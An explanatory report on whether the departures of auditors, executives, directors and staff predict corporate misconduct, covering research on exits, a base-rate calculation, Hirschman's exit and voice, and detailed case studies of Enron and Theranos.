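# Insider exits as predictors of corporate misconduct

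## Why a departure might say something about a company

An insider exit is the departure, by choice or not, of an auditor, executive, director or employee who has non-public knowledge of a company. Researchers in accounting, finance and law have studied whether such exits give early warning of accounting fraud, safety failures and other scandals. The question is hard because outsiders see so little. When a finance chief or board member leaves, the company may publish only a sentence or two about retirement or other commitments, and investors, regulators and journalists have to decide whether the notice means anything.

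Company notices seldom help explain a departure. A US public company must report the departure of a director or senior officer to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on Form 8-K. If a director leaves over a disagreement with the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must disclose it. Eckstein and Granov (2024), in *The Sound of Silence in Corporate Director Resignations*, collected 54,404 of these forms filed by the large companies in the S&P 500 from 2016 to 2024 and found 3,825 resignations of directors and senior executives. The companies attributed four of them, about one in a thousand, to a disagreement. Even in those cases, the dispute was often public before the company filed the form.

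Some executives and directors who resigned had disputes with the company that its filing did not mention. When Peter Thiel left the board of Meta in 2022, the company reported no disagreement, though press reports later described his objections to its metaverse strategy. Dave Morton quit as Tesla's chief accounting officer in 2018 after less than a month. Tesla's filing also cited no concerns, but according to later reports, Morton felt that executives had ignored warnings about the plan to take the company private. Nobody knows how many other resignations without a stated disagreement resemble these two. Thiel's disagreement was also about business strategy, and hidden disagreements are much more common than hidden misconduct.

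### Terms and a small calculation

Misconduct here means conduct that a court or regulator later found, or formally alleged, to have broken a law or binding rule. This definition leaves out undetected violations, which researchers have no good way to include because they need a public record to count from. Many use restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. A restatement can follow from an honest error, so it is a loose measure of fraud. A stricter measure is the Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Release (AAER), a published SEC action over accounting or auditing violations. Much of the research concerns outside directors, the board members who are not employees of the company. Some studies use the term "independent directors" for a slightly narrower group who also have no other close ties to the company.

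The base rate is the share of comparable companies that have the problem in a given period. The likelihood ratio is how much more common a signal is among companies with the problem than among those without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 1,000 companies are falsifying their accounts this year, a base rate of 2 per cent. If the finance chief leaves abruptly at 6 of those 20 (30 per cent) and at 98 of the 980 honest companies (10 per cent), the likelihood ratio is 3.

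An outsider who sees one of these exits can multiply the odds of fraud by that ratio:

odds after the exit = odds before the exit × likelihood ratio

Without knowing about any exits, the odds that a company has false accounts are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Learning of an abrupt exit triples the odds to 3 to 49, a probability of just under 6 per cent. Counting gives the same answer, since 6 of the group's 104 abrupt exits come from companies with false accounts. An abrupt exit is therefore evidence of fraud, but someone who assumed fraud after every one would be wrong about sixteen times in seventeen. These figures are hypothetical, and the report turns to real data later.

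Most real departures are innocent, as in the example. Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz (2015), in *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?*, modelled the ordinary reasons outside directors leave. The sample covered 16,497 directors at 2,282 companies between 1999 and 2010, according to a digest by the CFA Institute (2017). Directors were more likely to leave if they had reached 70, had missed meetings, or had recently joined other boards, and most departures were of this expected kind. Retirement alone accounted for a significant share. In 2004, 77 per cent of S&P 500 companies had a mandatory retirement age for outside directors, usually 70 or 72.

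Under the study's main definitions, a departure is a surprise if the director left even though the model had put the chance of another year's service above 75 per cent. Bad events became more likely in the twelve months after surprise departures, but not after expected ones. Most research on exits sorts departures in a similar way, but this can only screen out the innocent reasons for leaving that researchers can observe. Departures caused by illness or a falling-out with a colleague will usually be counted as surprises.

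### Three ways an exit can come before trouble

An insider who sees trouble coming may leave to avoid it. Outside directors have good reason to do so. Fahlenbrach and colleagues review earlier research which found that directors of companies facing fraud suits lose seats on other boards, and that boards have to meet more often when the share price has done badly. They also cite a 2009 survey in which 26 per cent of directors who had resigned, or planned to, gave worries about personal liability and reputation as a reason.

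If insiders leave to escape coming trouble, those who leave should be well informed, with a reputation to protect and somewhere else to go, and they should leave after the trouble is visible inside the company but before the public learns of it. *Do independent directors tell the truth, the whole truth* (Bar-Hava, Huang and colleagues, 2018) found a similar pattern. Directors were more likely to resign if they had stronger reputations or if their company's performance was about to weaken, and they tended to give benign reasons that nobody could check. An exit of this kind is evidence of trouble but doesn't cause it, since the scandal would have happened even if the director had stayed and kept quiet.

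Departures caused by a refusal to take part in misconduct follow a different pattern. Falsifying accounts generally requires a finance chief who cooperates, or at least does not look closely. One who objects may resign or be dismissed. The person leaving is therefore likely to hold a post the scheme depends on, and to leave before the misconduct begins, perhaps years before anyone exposes it. Such an exit is evidence that somebody was applying pressure, and it also brings the offence closer by making room for a more compliant successor.

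*Why Do CFOs Become Involved in Material Accounting Manipulations?* (Feng, Ge and colleagues, 2010) compared companies whose accounting manipulations came to light between 1982 and 2005 with similar companies that had no such record. Finance chiefs at the manipulating companies turned over significantly more often in the three years before the manipulation. Their pay gave them no unusual incentive to cheat, whereas their chief executives had more power and more equity at stake than those at the other companies. The paper interprets the turnover as a result of finance chiefs refusing to take part. That inference is reasonable, but the same pattern would appear if frequent turnover made manipulation easier by leaving companies with finance chiefs who did not yet know the books.

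A doctoral thesis by Zhang found a similar order of events on boards. Outside directors left at a higher rate from companies that broke securities laws than from comparable companies, but only before the violations started. Zhang takes this to mean that they left before they could be drawn in. The pattern fits refusal to take part better than flight from a fraud already under way, although a director who foresaw the violation and left without objecting to anyone would look the same in the data.

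A departure may also cause harm by itself. When a seasoned auditor, safety engineer or audit committee chair leaves, the successor knows less and lets through errors or abuses that the predecessor would have stopped. If this is the mechanism, the harm should be the same whatever the motive for leaving, so a retirement or a heart attack should be as harmful as a resignation in disgust. The harm should also be greatest where the knowledge was hardest to replace, and it should begin after the exit. An outsider could then infer nothing from the departure about whether anything was already wrong.

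Deaths allow a fairly clean test, since a director who dies did not leave because they expected a scandal. Fahlenbrach and colleagues found that adverse events were no more common after directors died, and that operating performance did not deteriorate. This suggests that bad events follow surprise departures because the directors saw trouble coming, not because losing them harmed the company. The result is better at ruling out a large effect from losing a director than a small one. Nguyen and Nielsen studied 108 sudden director deaths and found that share prices fell on average at the news, with the fall coming from the deaths of directors who mattered particularly to their boards. Fahlenbrach's result also does not carry over to people who run daily operations, such as plant operators and chief accountants, whose knowledge the company uses constantly rather than only at meetings.

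An outsider can rarely tell whether a single exit is a case of flight, refusal or loss, but each calls for different evidence. For flight, the relevant exits are unexplained ones by people with good information and good alternatives. For refusal, they are exits from posts that carry a veto, and it also matters who got the job next. For loss, every exit counts, including the retirements and deaths that an observer would discard when looking for flight or refusal, and the useful facts are how many people left and how well the company replaced them.

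### Exit and voice

A leaver who knows of misconduct could also speak up. The standard terms for this choice come from the economist Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. People who are dissatisfied with a company or other organisation can leave, which is exit, or stay and complain, which is voice. Hirschman (1980), an essay of the same title that revisits the book, contrasts the rich detail that voice supplies with the "bareness and blankness of silent exit". Hirschman had mainly customers in mind, but the contrast fits insiders even better, because an insider who complains can identify the false entry or the skipped inspection, while a silent departure suggests at most that something may be wrong.

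Departures do not always reveal discontent. Hirschman points out that when customers move back and forth between equally poor suppliers, each supplier gains new customers as fast as it loses old ones, and none notices the discontent. Similarly, a company that promptly replaces its unhappy staff can miss their discontent, as can anyone who follows the company through its headcount.

Departures can also weaken protest, because the people who might have protested are gone. Hirschman reports a study by J. S. MacDonald of rural Italy in the decade before the First World War, in which provinces with more emigration had a lower socialist vote and less labour militancy. *Taking Voice Seriously*, a later discussion of Hirschman's work, argues that people with few chances to leave are readier to act together and speak up, which shows leaders where they have gone too far. If this holds for companies,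 leaders may hear fewer warnings when objectors can easily find other jobs.

Insiders have further reasons to go quietly. Directors who publicise bad news while still in office risk a lawsuit for disloyalty to the company. Resigning in protest is also risky, as Eckstein and Granov explain. Two 2013 decisions of Delaware's Court of Chancery, *Puda Coal* and *Fuqi*, left directors unsure whether resigning from a troubled company might itself breach their duties to shareholders. Other boards tend to see a director who protests as a troublemaker and appoint someone else. Friendship with colleagues and concern for the value of their own shares also discourage directors from protesting. The company has reason to word the filing as blandly as it can, since an open protest can lead to a fall in the share price, lawsuits and SEC scrutiny.

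Jezer-Morton's *Walking Away Rather Than Blowing the Whistle* describes a study by Yanmin Gao, Jeong-Bon Kim, Desmond Tsang and Haibin Wu. They found that outside directors left fraudulent companies at abnormally high rates during the fraud and before its discovery, and at even higher rates when the fraud was serious. Tsang interprets this to mean that instead of fixing the problem, directors "would just elect to walk away". The researchers did not interview any directors, so they inferred this motive from the timing of the departures.

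*Upheaval in the Boardroom* (Dewally and Peck, 2010) found that half of the outside directors who announced their own resignations publicly criticised the company, while the other half said they were busy. The critics were finance professionals who had sat on the audit and compensation committees. Directors who left without an announcement were mostly retirees in their mid-sixties. The share of critics is much higher than Eckstein and Granov's one in a thousand, largely because Dewally and Peck studied 52 announcements that directors chose to make, while Eckstein and Granov included every resignation their companies filed.

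Hirschman argues that speaking up can feel less like a burden and more like a reward when the public interest is at stake. Customers therefore stop buying a food when its taste declines, but complain when it becomes a health hazard. By this reasoning, open warnings should be more common before accidents than before accounting frauds. But the people in Hirschman's examples were customers and shareholders, who could complain without losing their livelihood.

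### Looking back from frauds and forward from departures

Researchers can start from the scandals or from the exits, and the two designs answer different questions. Feng and colleagues started from the scandals. They took companies that the SEC had caught, added a control group, and compared how often finance chiefs had left beforehand. Accounts of single scandals, such as the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001, also start from the scandal, but usually have no control group.

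A backward-looking study with a control group can estimate the likelihood ratio. It cannot estimate the chance that a company with an abrupt exit is committing fraud, because the researcher chooses how many frauds to include. In the invented example, a researcher might match the 20 fraudulent companies with 20 honest ones. Abrupt exits would occur at 6 of the fraudulent companies and, at a rate of 10 per cent, at 2 of the honest ones. The ratio is still 3, but 75 per cent of the exits in the sample are at fraudulent companies, compared with 6 per cent in the full group of 1,000. Readers of such studies, and of newspaper stories about executives who left before a collapse, easily mistake the first percentage for the second.

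Fahlenbrach and colleagues started with departures and looked at what happened over the following twelve months. This design includes innocent departures and puts the researcher in roughly the same position as an outsider on the day a departure is announced. It also needs a very large sample because fraud is rare, so forward-looking studies tend to count more common events such as restatements, shareholder lawsuits and sharp falls in the share price, many of which involve no misconduct.

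Undetected fraud is a problem for both designs. Feng and colleagues accept that some of their control companies may have manipulated their accounts without the SEC noticing, but argue that this matters only if the SEC tends to pursue companies with the features under study. Exits could be such a feature, since Eckstein and Granov observe that a resignation in protest can itself encourage SEC enforcement. If regulators look harder at companies with conspicuous exits, those companies will be over-represented among known frauds, and the likelihood ratio will be too high. Quiet exits, which make up nearly all exits, should distort it less.

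## Enron in 2001: senior departures and how outsiders read them

Enron, a Houston energy company, reported revenue of $101 billion for 2000 and filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001. Its chief executive, Jeffrey Skilling, had resigned on 14 August after about six months in the job, and several other senior people had left earlier in the year. Some people took these exits very seriously, though popular accounts tend to treat them as a warning that everybody missed. Later investigations and trials produced an unusually full record of who thought what at the time.

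### What Enron hid

Much of the deception ran through partnerships that Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, and a subordinate, Michael Kopper, managed while working for the company. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), produced by a committee of Enron's board after the scandal broke, concluded that Enron used the partnerships for deals it could not, or would not, make with unrelated companies. Accounting rules allowed Enron to keep such an entity's debts off its balance sheet only if an independent investor controlled the entity and put in at least 3 per cent of the entity's assets, with that money at risk throughout. Some of the entities failed this test. When Enron corrected its accounts in November 2001, it cut its reported profits for 1997 to 2000 by $508 million, or 19 per cent.

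Enron used other entities, called the Raptors, to disguise investment losses. It owned stakes in volatile technology companies and had recorded their rising value as profit. It then arranged for a Raptor to cover any later fall in price, so it could keep reporting the gain. But the Raptors relied on Enron's own shares to meet these promises, so Enron was insuring itself. When the technology stocks and Enron's shares fell together, the Raptors could not pay. Powers and colleagues estimated that such deals inflated earnings by almost $1 billion between the third quarter of 2000 and the third quarter of 2001.

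Enron also booked the expected profit on long-term energy contracts as soon as it signed them, using its own estimates of future prices. Gains it had not yet received made up more than half of its reported pre-tax profit for 2000. By the spring of 2001 the retail energy unit faced large losses on its contracts, and Enron hid them by moving the unit's trading into a bigger division. Mark Koenig, the head of investor relations, later pleaded guilty to misleading analysts. CorpWatch's *10 Enron Players* reports Koenig's claim that Skilling told analysts in July 2001 that Enron had reorganised a unit for efficiency, when the purpose was to hide losses. It also reports that Koenig admitted giving analysts the same misleading explanation that year.

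### Who left, and why

Two days before Skilling's resignation became public, Kean (2001), Enron's chief of staff, circulated draft answers to the questions the company expected. One question named four senior people who had recently left and asked whether a management shake-up was under way. The draft answer was that Enron had always had turnover as it moved in and out of businesses, and that some people had become wealthy and wanted to do other things.

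| Date | Who left | Reason given at the time | What emerged later |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2001 | Cliff Baxter, senior executive in charge of corporate development | Ordinary turnover | Rumours inside Enron that Baxter had complained to Skilling |
| Mid-2001 | Lou Pai, former head of the retail energy unit | Ordinary turnover | Made over $265 million from Enron options and shares; settled an SEC insider-trading case in 2008 |
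| By August 2001 | Two executives, Bhatnagar and Bannantine | Ordinary turnover | No criminal charges |
| 14 August 2001 | Jeffrey Skilling, chief executive | "Personal reasons" | Convicted in 2006 of conspiracy, securities fraud and insider trading |
| 24 October 2001 | Andrew Fastow, finance chief | Loss of investor confidence after press reports on the partnerships | Pleaded guilty in 2004; six-year prison sentence |

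Of these exits, Baxter's comes closest to a resignation in protest, though the evidence is thin. Sherron Watkins, an Enron vice-president, told the U.S. House of Representatives in February 2002 that she had heard rumours of Baxter complaining to Skilling, who did nothing. Baxter had died the month before without testifying. Watkins also said that Baxter's corporate development work passed to Fastow. Fastow ran the partnerships, so if Baxter left over them, Fastow gained from his departure.

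Bloomberg Línea's *Enron's Cast of Characters* (2021) dates Pai's exit to about six months before the collapse. It looks more like that of a rich man cashing in, as Enron's prepared answer implied. But Pai had run the unit whose losses Enron was hiding, and the SEC alleged that he sold shares while knowing about the unit's problems. He paid $31.5 million to settle the case without admitting wrongdoing. His wealth and his inside knowledge may both have led him to leave.

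Rebecca Mark resigned in August 2000 as head of Azurix, Enron's water company, after its share price collapsed. That public failure is enough to explain her departure without any fraud. Kenneth Rice, who had run Enron's broadband business, left in 2001. The SEC charged him in May 2003 over false claims about that business, and he later pleaded guilty to securities fraud.

Skilling's explanation changed within a day. The press release from Enron (2001) attributed his resignation to unspecified personal reasons. Skilling's prepared remarks in Kean's draft two days earlier had said the weak share price made matters worse, but the release left this out. Emshwiller (2001), in *Enron's Skilling Cites Stock-Price Plunge As Main Reason for Leaving CEO Post*, then reported an interview in which Skilling said he would probably not have felt pressure to leave if the price had held up. According to Fox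 News, Kenneth Lay, the chairman and returning chief executive, later told Enron's internal inquiry that Skilling had been unable to sleep over the falling share price.

Skilling told Congress in February 2002 that he had not believed Enron was in financial peril when he left. The jury that convicted him four years later found that he had taken part in the fraud. One count concerned 500,000 shares he sold on 17 September 2001, five weeks after resigning, although Kean's draft answers had assured investors that he meant to keep his stock. The jury did not have to decide why he resigned, and its verdict did not settle the question. He could have known about the fraud and also been exhausted and upset about the share price, especially as the Raptors depended on it.

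### How different people read Skilling's exit

Enron announced Skilling's resignation after the stock market closed on 14 August, when its shares stood at $42.93, down from more than $84 in January. The next day they fell as low as $36.87 before closing at $40.25, down 6.2 per cent. Oil & Gas Journal's *Enron stock closes down after Skilling resignation* (2001) put the volume at nearly eight times the daily average. By 24 August, the shares had lost about 14 per cent since the announcement, according to BusinessWeek's *Enron's Ken Lay* (2001).

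Investors treated the exit as bad news, but these falls were too small for them to have seen it as anything close to proof of a ruinous fraud. If they marked the shares down only because they saw a greater chance of a fraud that would make the shares worthless, a fall of 6 per cent would mean they had raised their estimate of that chance by about 6 percentage points, and a fall of 14 per cent by about 14 points. Some of the drop presumably reflected the loss of an admired chief executive, so the real increase was probably smaller.

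On a conference call the evening Skilling's resignation was announced, Curt Launer of Credit Suisse First Boston asked whether Enron would be disclosing anything else behind the news, and Skilling replied that there was nothing to disclose. Carol Coale of Prudential Securities told the Los Angeles Times (*Enron's CEO Steps Down After 6 Months*, 2001) that it seemed odd to walk away from severance pay worth millions. The severance was a weaker clue than it seemed, because Skilling would have received it only if Enron had forced him out. BusinessWeek reported a more telling one, which was that Enron would have forgiven a $2 million loan if he had stayed another four and a half months, until the end of December.

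Few analysts acted on these doubts. Merrill Lynch lowered its rating from buy to neutral because of the uncertainty. Ron Barone of UBS Warburg complained that Enron's behind-the-scenes financial engineering had increased, but expected clearer reporting now that Skilling was gone. The Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's staff report *Financial Oversight of Enron* tracked the ratings of fifteen firms. A week before Skilling's resignation, thirteen rated the shares a buy or strong buy. On 17 October, the day after Enron announced a $1.2 billion reduction in shareholders' equity, all fifteen did, including Merrill Lynch. Twelve still did when Fastow left on 24 October, and ten on 8 November, when Enron said it would restate its accounts and the shares stood at $8.41. Several of these analysts worked for banks that earned large fees from Enron, which gave them a reason to accept Lay's assurance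 that there was "no other shoe to fall".

James Chanos ran Kynikos Associates, an investment firm that specialises in short selling, or betting that a company's shares will fall. In testimony printed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Lessons Learned From Enron's Collapse* (2002), he said his firm had been betting against Enron since November 2000. In the spring of 2001 the firm heard that several senior executives were leaving, and its conviction grew when Enron confirmed the departures. Chanos considered chief executive Jeffrey Skilling's resignation the most important story of that August. He knew of "no louder alarm bell in a controversial company" than a chief executive's sudden, unexplained exit, and the firm increased its bet.

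Chanos and the analysts could have given the resignation the same weight and reached opposite conclusions if they started from different estimates of the chance of serious fraud. With the invented likelihood ratio of 3 from the earlier example, an analyst who put that chance at 2 per cent would have raised it to just under 6 per cent, and might reasonably have kept the shares. A short seller who already put it at 25 per cent would have raised it to 50 per cent. Chanos limited his rule to controversial companies, where fraud is more likely to begin with. He was also speaking after Enron had collapsed, and did not tell the committee how often he had been wrong about similar resignations. But his firm had risked money on this view in August, before the outcome was known.

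Skilling's resignation gave the *Wall Street Journal* and the SEC a reason to look into Enron. John Emshwiller, who had interviewed Skilling, then examined Enron's filings, and on 17 October he and Rebecca Smith published the first of a series of stories about Fastow's partnerships. The Senate staff found that the SEC's Fort Worth office opened an informal inquiry around the time Skilling left, prompted by his sudden resignation and by press reports on Enron's accounting.

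Watkins had better information than any of them. She had lost her job in the spring of 2001 in a round of cuts unrelated to fraud, and had returned in June to work for Fastow, as Powers and colleagues recount. While reviewing assets that Enron might sell, she found that the Raptors owed the company more than $700 million that they could not pay. She told the House that she was afraid to confront Skilling without another job lined up, and expected him to do nothing anyway. When he resigned, she wrote an anonymous letter to Lay. Time's *What Did They Know And...When Did They Know It?* quotes the letter, in which she guessed that Skilling saw no way to repair the damage and would rather "abandon ship now" than leave in disgrace later. CFO magazine reported that at the 2006 trial she recalled thinking that Skilling knew things were bad and was getting out.

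Watkins already knew the accounts were false because she had seen the figures. Skilling's resignation convinced her that he knew too, and it removed the person she least wanted to complain to. Hirschman's work suggests that people who leave often weaken protest among those who stay, but Skilling's exit made it easier for Watkins to speak up.

Watkins's warning went to a law firm, Vinson & Elkins, which had worked on some of the partnership deals. The firm agreed not to question the accounting advice of Andersen, Enron's auditor. It interviewed eight Enron officers and two Andersen partners before it spoke to Watkins, but no former officers or employees, and so none of the people who had left that year. In October it reported nothing worse than "bad cosmetics".

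### Objectors who moved to other jobs inside Enron

Some of the people who objected to the partnerships never appeared on any list of departures. Jeffrey McMahon, Enron's treasurer, reported to Fastow and had to negotiate for Enron against Fastow's partnerships. In March 2000 he took the problem to Skilling. Powers and colleagues reproduce McMahon's handwritten notes for the meeting, in which he wrote that Fastow was pressing him to accept a deal he thought was against Enron's interests, and that resistance affected people's bonuses. Skilling recalled discussing only McMahon's pay. Shortly afterwards McMahon accepted a transfer to another post at Enron, away from the partnerships.

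McMahon's successor as treasurer, Ben Glisan, designed the first Raptor, shared in the profits of another partnership deal, and later pleaded guilty to conspiracy. This matches the sequence that Feng and colleagues inferred from the turnover of finance chiefs, except that McMahon moved to another post instead of leaving. He later became Enron's president, the post he held when he testified at the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Collapse of the Enron Corporation* (2002). According to PBS (2002), he and Watkins both told senators that Skilling had been warned and had not acted.

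Vincent Kaminski, who led a research group of quantitative analysts, testified at the 2006 trial that he had opposed the first deal with a Fastow partnership in 1999, and that Skilling then moved his group out of the risk control department. Watkins told the House that Fastow wanted to have her fired when he learned of her letter, and Enron moved her to human resources at her own request.

Anyone counting departures would have missed all three. McMahon's transfer would have been the most useful to know about, because it came just before Enron set up the Raptors and well over a year before Skilling resigned. An outsider might have noticed that Enron had a new treasurer, but large companies routinely move their managers around, and only a few insiders knew the reason for this move.

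### What the exits added

Anyone who read Enron's filings closely could have doubted the company before the executives began to leave. Chanos started from its 1999 annual report, which showed a return on capital of about 7 per cent when he thought the capital cost Enron closer to 9 per cent. He could not understand the notes on deals with partnerships run by a senior Enron executive. He also saw that insiders were selling their shares heavily. Skilling had made $62 million from stock options in 2000, and Lay $123 million. In May 2001 an independent research firm, Off Wall Street, valued the shares at half their $60 price, and by then some investment newsletters were already telling readers to sell. By the evening of 14 August the shares had lost almost half their value since January. The exits confirmed the view of people who already doubted Enron because of its accounts.

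The exits were a poor guide to which executives were guilty. BusinessWeek listed seven executives whom Lay might promote after Skilling left. Four of them, including Fastow and the chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, later pleaded guilty to crimes at Enron. The jury that convicted Skilling also convicted Lay, who had extended his contract to 2005, but a judge set aside Lay's verdict because he died before he could appeal. Most of the people who ran the fraud stayed until it came out. Among those who left earlier, Skilling and Rice took part in the fraud, Pai probably knew about some of the losses, Baxter may have objected, and Mark had a good reason to leave that investors could see.

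Skilling's resignation also helped to bring the fraud to light. It led Watkins to write her letter, drew in a reporter and was one reason for the SEC's inquiry. It also pushed down the share price, which weakened the Raptors because they relied on Enron's stock, and brought the price closer to the levels at which some of Enron's other contracts would require early payment. Had Skilling stayed, the losses would still have been there, but they might have surfaced months later. The gap between his exit and the scandal was short partly because of the exit itself, so it does not measure how far ahead a resignation gives warning.

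Enron shows that a chief executive's sudden exit can come shortly before the exposure of a huge fraud, and that some outsiders can profit from taking it seriously. It cannot provide a likelihood ratio, because that requires knowing how often chief executives leave abruptly when nothing is wrong. People remember Skilling's resignation because of what followed, and have mostly forgotten similar resignations at companies where no scandal followed. The spring departures also seem more sinister because of what came after them. A fair test of Chanos's rule would take every controversial company whose chief executive left suddenly in 2001, including those where the official reason turned out to be true, and count how many were hiding a fraud.

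## Theranos: staff who left and why the warnings did not travel

Theranos, a blood-testing company in Palo Alto, California, lost its finance chief, a director, several scientists and a laboratory director between 2006 and 2014. Some of them could have described exactly what was wrong, but hardly anyone outside the company noticed that they had left. When Enron's chief executive resigned, by contrast, the company announced it, analysts asked questions and the share price fell.

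Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003 and ran it until 2018. Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, who was in a relationship with Holmes from 2004 to 2016, joined in 2009 and became president.

### What Theranos claimed

From 2010 to 2015, Holmes and Balwani told investors that Theranos had built one small analyser that could run any test a conventional laboratory ran, more accurately and on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023) summarises the trial evidence against these claims. The Edison, the only Theranos device that tested patients' blood, never ran more than 12 types of test, and the company had stopped using it by July 2015. Theranos ran most patients' tests on machines it had bought from other manufacturers, but Holmes told *Fortune* in June 2014 that it bought no analysers from anyone else.

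Holmes also put the logos of Pfizer and two other drug companies on favourable reports that Theranos had written. She presented them as the drug companies' own findings to Walgreens, the pharmacy chain that offered the tests in its shops. She told investors that the US military was using the device in the field, which it never did. Holmes forecast $140 million in revenue for 2014, but Theranos had about $150,000 that year and none in 2012 or 2013. Prosecutors said she and Balwani raised more than $800 million.

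### Who left, and what they knew

| Left | Who | What the person knew | What Theranos did next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | Henry Mosley, finance chief | Staff had faked results in demonstrations | Went for years without a finance chief |
| 2007 | Avie Tevanian, director | Forecasts had no visible contracts behind them | Kept the same leadership |
| Before September 2013 | Several scientists | No test on the device was ready for patients | Launched on schedule |
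| April 2014 | Erika Cheung, laboratory associate | The device kept failing its quality checks | Kept testing patients on it |
| 2014 | Tyler Shultz, junior employee | Much the same as Cheung | Dismissed the complaint |
| November 2014 | Adam Rosendorff, laboratory director | Patients were getting wrong results | Hired Balwani's dermatologist |

John Carreyrou, the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who later exposed Theranos, describes the two earliest exits in a 2018 book. Mosley, the finance chief (not Daniel Mosley, an investor whom Holmes later defrauded), learned that when the device failed during a demonstration, staff sometimes showed visitors a result recorded earlier. He told Holmes that this had to stop, and she dismissed him. No court has tested this account, because the trials dealt with later events. If it is right, Mosley's exit closely fits the pattern of refusal that Feng and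 colleagues inferred from the turnover of finance chiefs. He held a post that carried a veto, objected, and left more than three years before the period to which prosecutors dated the fraud.

Tevanian, a former head of software at Apple, served on the board for about a year. According to Carreyrou, he asked to see the contracts behind Holmes's revenue forecasts and never got them, while the product was repeatedly delayed. He resigned after a quarrel over his right to buy a departing colleague's shares. His worries proved justified, and he had good reason to distrust Holmes. But missed forecasts and late products are also common at honest start-ups, so he had rather less evidence than Mosley that anyone was cheating.

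The scientists who left in 2013 had much firmer knowledge. Walgreens had made its next payment depend on a launch that September. Surekha Gangakhedkar, a long-serving Theranos scientist, testified that successive versions of the device had persistent faults and that Holmes knew of them. By the launch date, Theranos had not validated any test for patients on its own machines, meaning it had not shown that the results were reliable enough to use. Holmes responded to the scientists' concerns by saying that she had made a promise to the customer. Several scientists felt they had to resign because patients were about to receive the results.

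Cheung joined the following month, straight from university, and ran patients' samples on the Edison. Judge Jacqueline Nguyen's opinion for the federal appeals court, reprinted in the *Appendix* (2026) to a Supreme Court petition, explains the check that Cheung's doubts were based on. Before testing patients' blood, she ran a sample of known concentration, and the machine had to return a value within an acceptable range. By her estimate, about one check in four failed. Staff did not use a device that had just failed, but Cheung reasoned that switching to another did not help much when the whole system failed so often.

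Shultz, a grandson of the Theranos board member and former US secretary of state George Shultz, took similar concerns directly to Holmes in early 2014 and resigned that year. Rosendorff, who had run the clinical laboratory since April 2013, also complained to Holmes and Balwani, and concluded that they cared more about publicity and fundraising than about patients. He testified that he felt pressured to vouch for results he did not trust. Before resigning, he took steps to preserve evidence and considered how best to reveal what was happening.

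Investors were still buying shares during these months. RDV, the DeVos family's investment firm, and Daniel Mosley invested in October 2014. By then the scientists had been gone for a year and Cheung for six months, and Rosendorff was a few weeks from leaving.

### Why the information stayed inside

Few people at Theranos knew both what investors were hearing and what was true. Laboratory staff knew how the Edison performed, but Holmes made many of her claims about drug companies, revenue and the military in private meetings and documents for investors. The corporate controller, Han Spivey, knew that there was no revenue, and another employee, Daniel Edlin, knew that the army had never used the device on wounded soldiers. Prosecutors charged seven kinds of false statement, and a typical employee who left the laboratory could have contradicted two or three of them.

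According to Carreyrou, Holmes reinforced this separation by keeping the engineers and chemists apart, so each group knew little of the other's problems. When investors and other important guests came for a demonstration, staff put them in a room with a Theranos device running what employees called a "null protocol", which did no test. Machines that Theranos had bought processed some of the samples elsewhere. Regulators who visited the laboratory in 2013 followed a route that passed only the bought machines.

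Employees who left had also signed confidentiality agreements, which let the company treat almost anything they said about its technology as a breach. Since 2011, an SEC rule has forbidden anyone to use such an agreement to stop a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency. But the rule doesn't protect someone who talks to a journalist or a prospective investor, and even a weak lawsuit is expensive to defend. A former employee in her early twenties may also not know which disclosures the rule protects.

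In spring 2015, Holmes and Balwani learned that Carreyrou was investigating Theranos and set out to identify his sources. By May, Balwani had texted Holmes the names of Shultz, Cheung and Rosendorff, and Holmes replied that she knew. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Holmes tried to silence all three with threats of lawsuits. At trial, she admitted that she had been aggressive and claimed to regret it. Shultz later told the *Wall Street Journal* that his parents had spent more than $400,000 on lawyers, and that he believed private investigators were following him. Cheung has described a man waiting outside her new workplace to hand her a letter from Theranos's lawyers, addressed to a home where she was staying temporarily. These threats came a year after Shultz and Cheung had left, so they could have deterred departing staff in 2014 only if those staff expected them. Theranos's reputation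 for litigation gave them reason to.

Theranos was also a private company, so it did not have to follow the rules that make public companies report the departure of senior officers and directors. It could dismiss its finance chief without announcing it. In 2001, the short seller James Chanos heard that executives were leaving Enron, checked, and increased his bet against the company. Nobody could bet against Theranos because its shares did not trade on any market, so no professional sceptic stood to make money by tracking down former staff, and no fall in the share price could prompt others to ask why.

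Investors had money at stake and so had reason to check Theranos's claims. In January 2014, the healthcare investment fund PFM sent Holmes and Balwani two pages of technical questions, to leave no ambiguity about what the device could do. They answered that it had no limitations. Daniel Mosley thought the best evidence was a report he took to be a Pfizer study, but Holmes had added the Pfizer logo to it. Lisa Peterson, who handled RDV's investment, testified that the firm had been careful not to go around Holmes because it feared losing the chance to invest. Anyone who had worked in the laboratory could have told investors that Theranos tested patients' blood on other companies' machines. Investors repeatedly told the jury that they would have been shocked to learn this.

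### How the warnings got out

The first outlet that staff tried did not work. While still at Theranos, Shultz wrote under a false name to New York State's laboratory regulator about proficiency testing, in which a laboratory shows an outside body that its results are accurate. He complained that Theranos tested these samples differently from patients' blood. Mark Pandori, another former laboratory director, later testified to the same problem. Theranos ran the proficiency samples on machines bought from other companies, but ran some patients' samples on its own devices. An official replied that the practice Shultz described would break the rules, but no public action followed.

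Carreyrou put several former employees' accounts together, which no regulator or investor had done. His article of 15 October 2015 reported that the Theranos device could run only a few tests and that the company did most of its testing on machines bought from other companies. The article appeared nine years after Mosley's dismissal and eighteen months after Cheung's resignation. Holmes had tried to stop publication, and afterwards she said on television that every Theranos test could run on the company's own device, although none were being run on it at that point.

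In September 2015, Cheung wrote to the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees clinical laboratories, and its inspectors arrived unannounced that month. They found failings that put patients in "immediate jeopardy" and found that Theranos had kept reporting results after its quality checks failed. Holmes conceded at trial that the inspectors' report confirmed what Cheung and Shultz had told the company in early 2014. In March 2016, Theranos voided all of the 50,000 to 60,000 results its device had produced in 2014 and 2015. It closed the clinical laboratory later that year and dissolved in 2018.

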